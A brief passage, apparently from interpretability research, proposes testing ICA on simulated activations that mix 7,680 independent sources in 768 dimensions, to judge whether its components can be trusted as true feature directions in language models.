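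The same idea can test the limit on the number of components. One could simulate activations that mix 7,680 independent sources in 768 dimensions, then count how many of ICA's components lie close to a true direction. Success would not prove that a language model's own features are independent, because the simulation assumes independent sources. But if ICA failed even under these conditions, its components in real activations would be poor candidates for true sources, even if they were easy to label.
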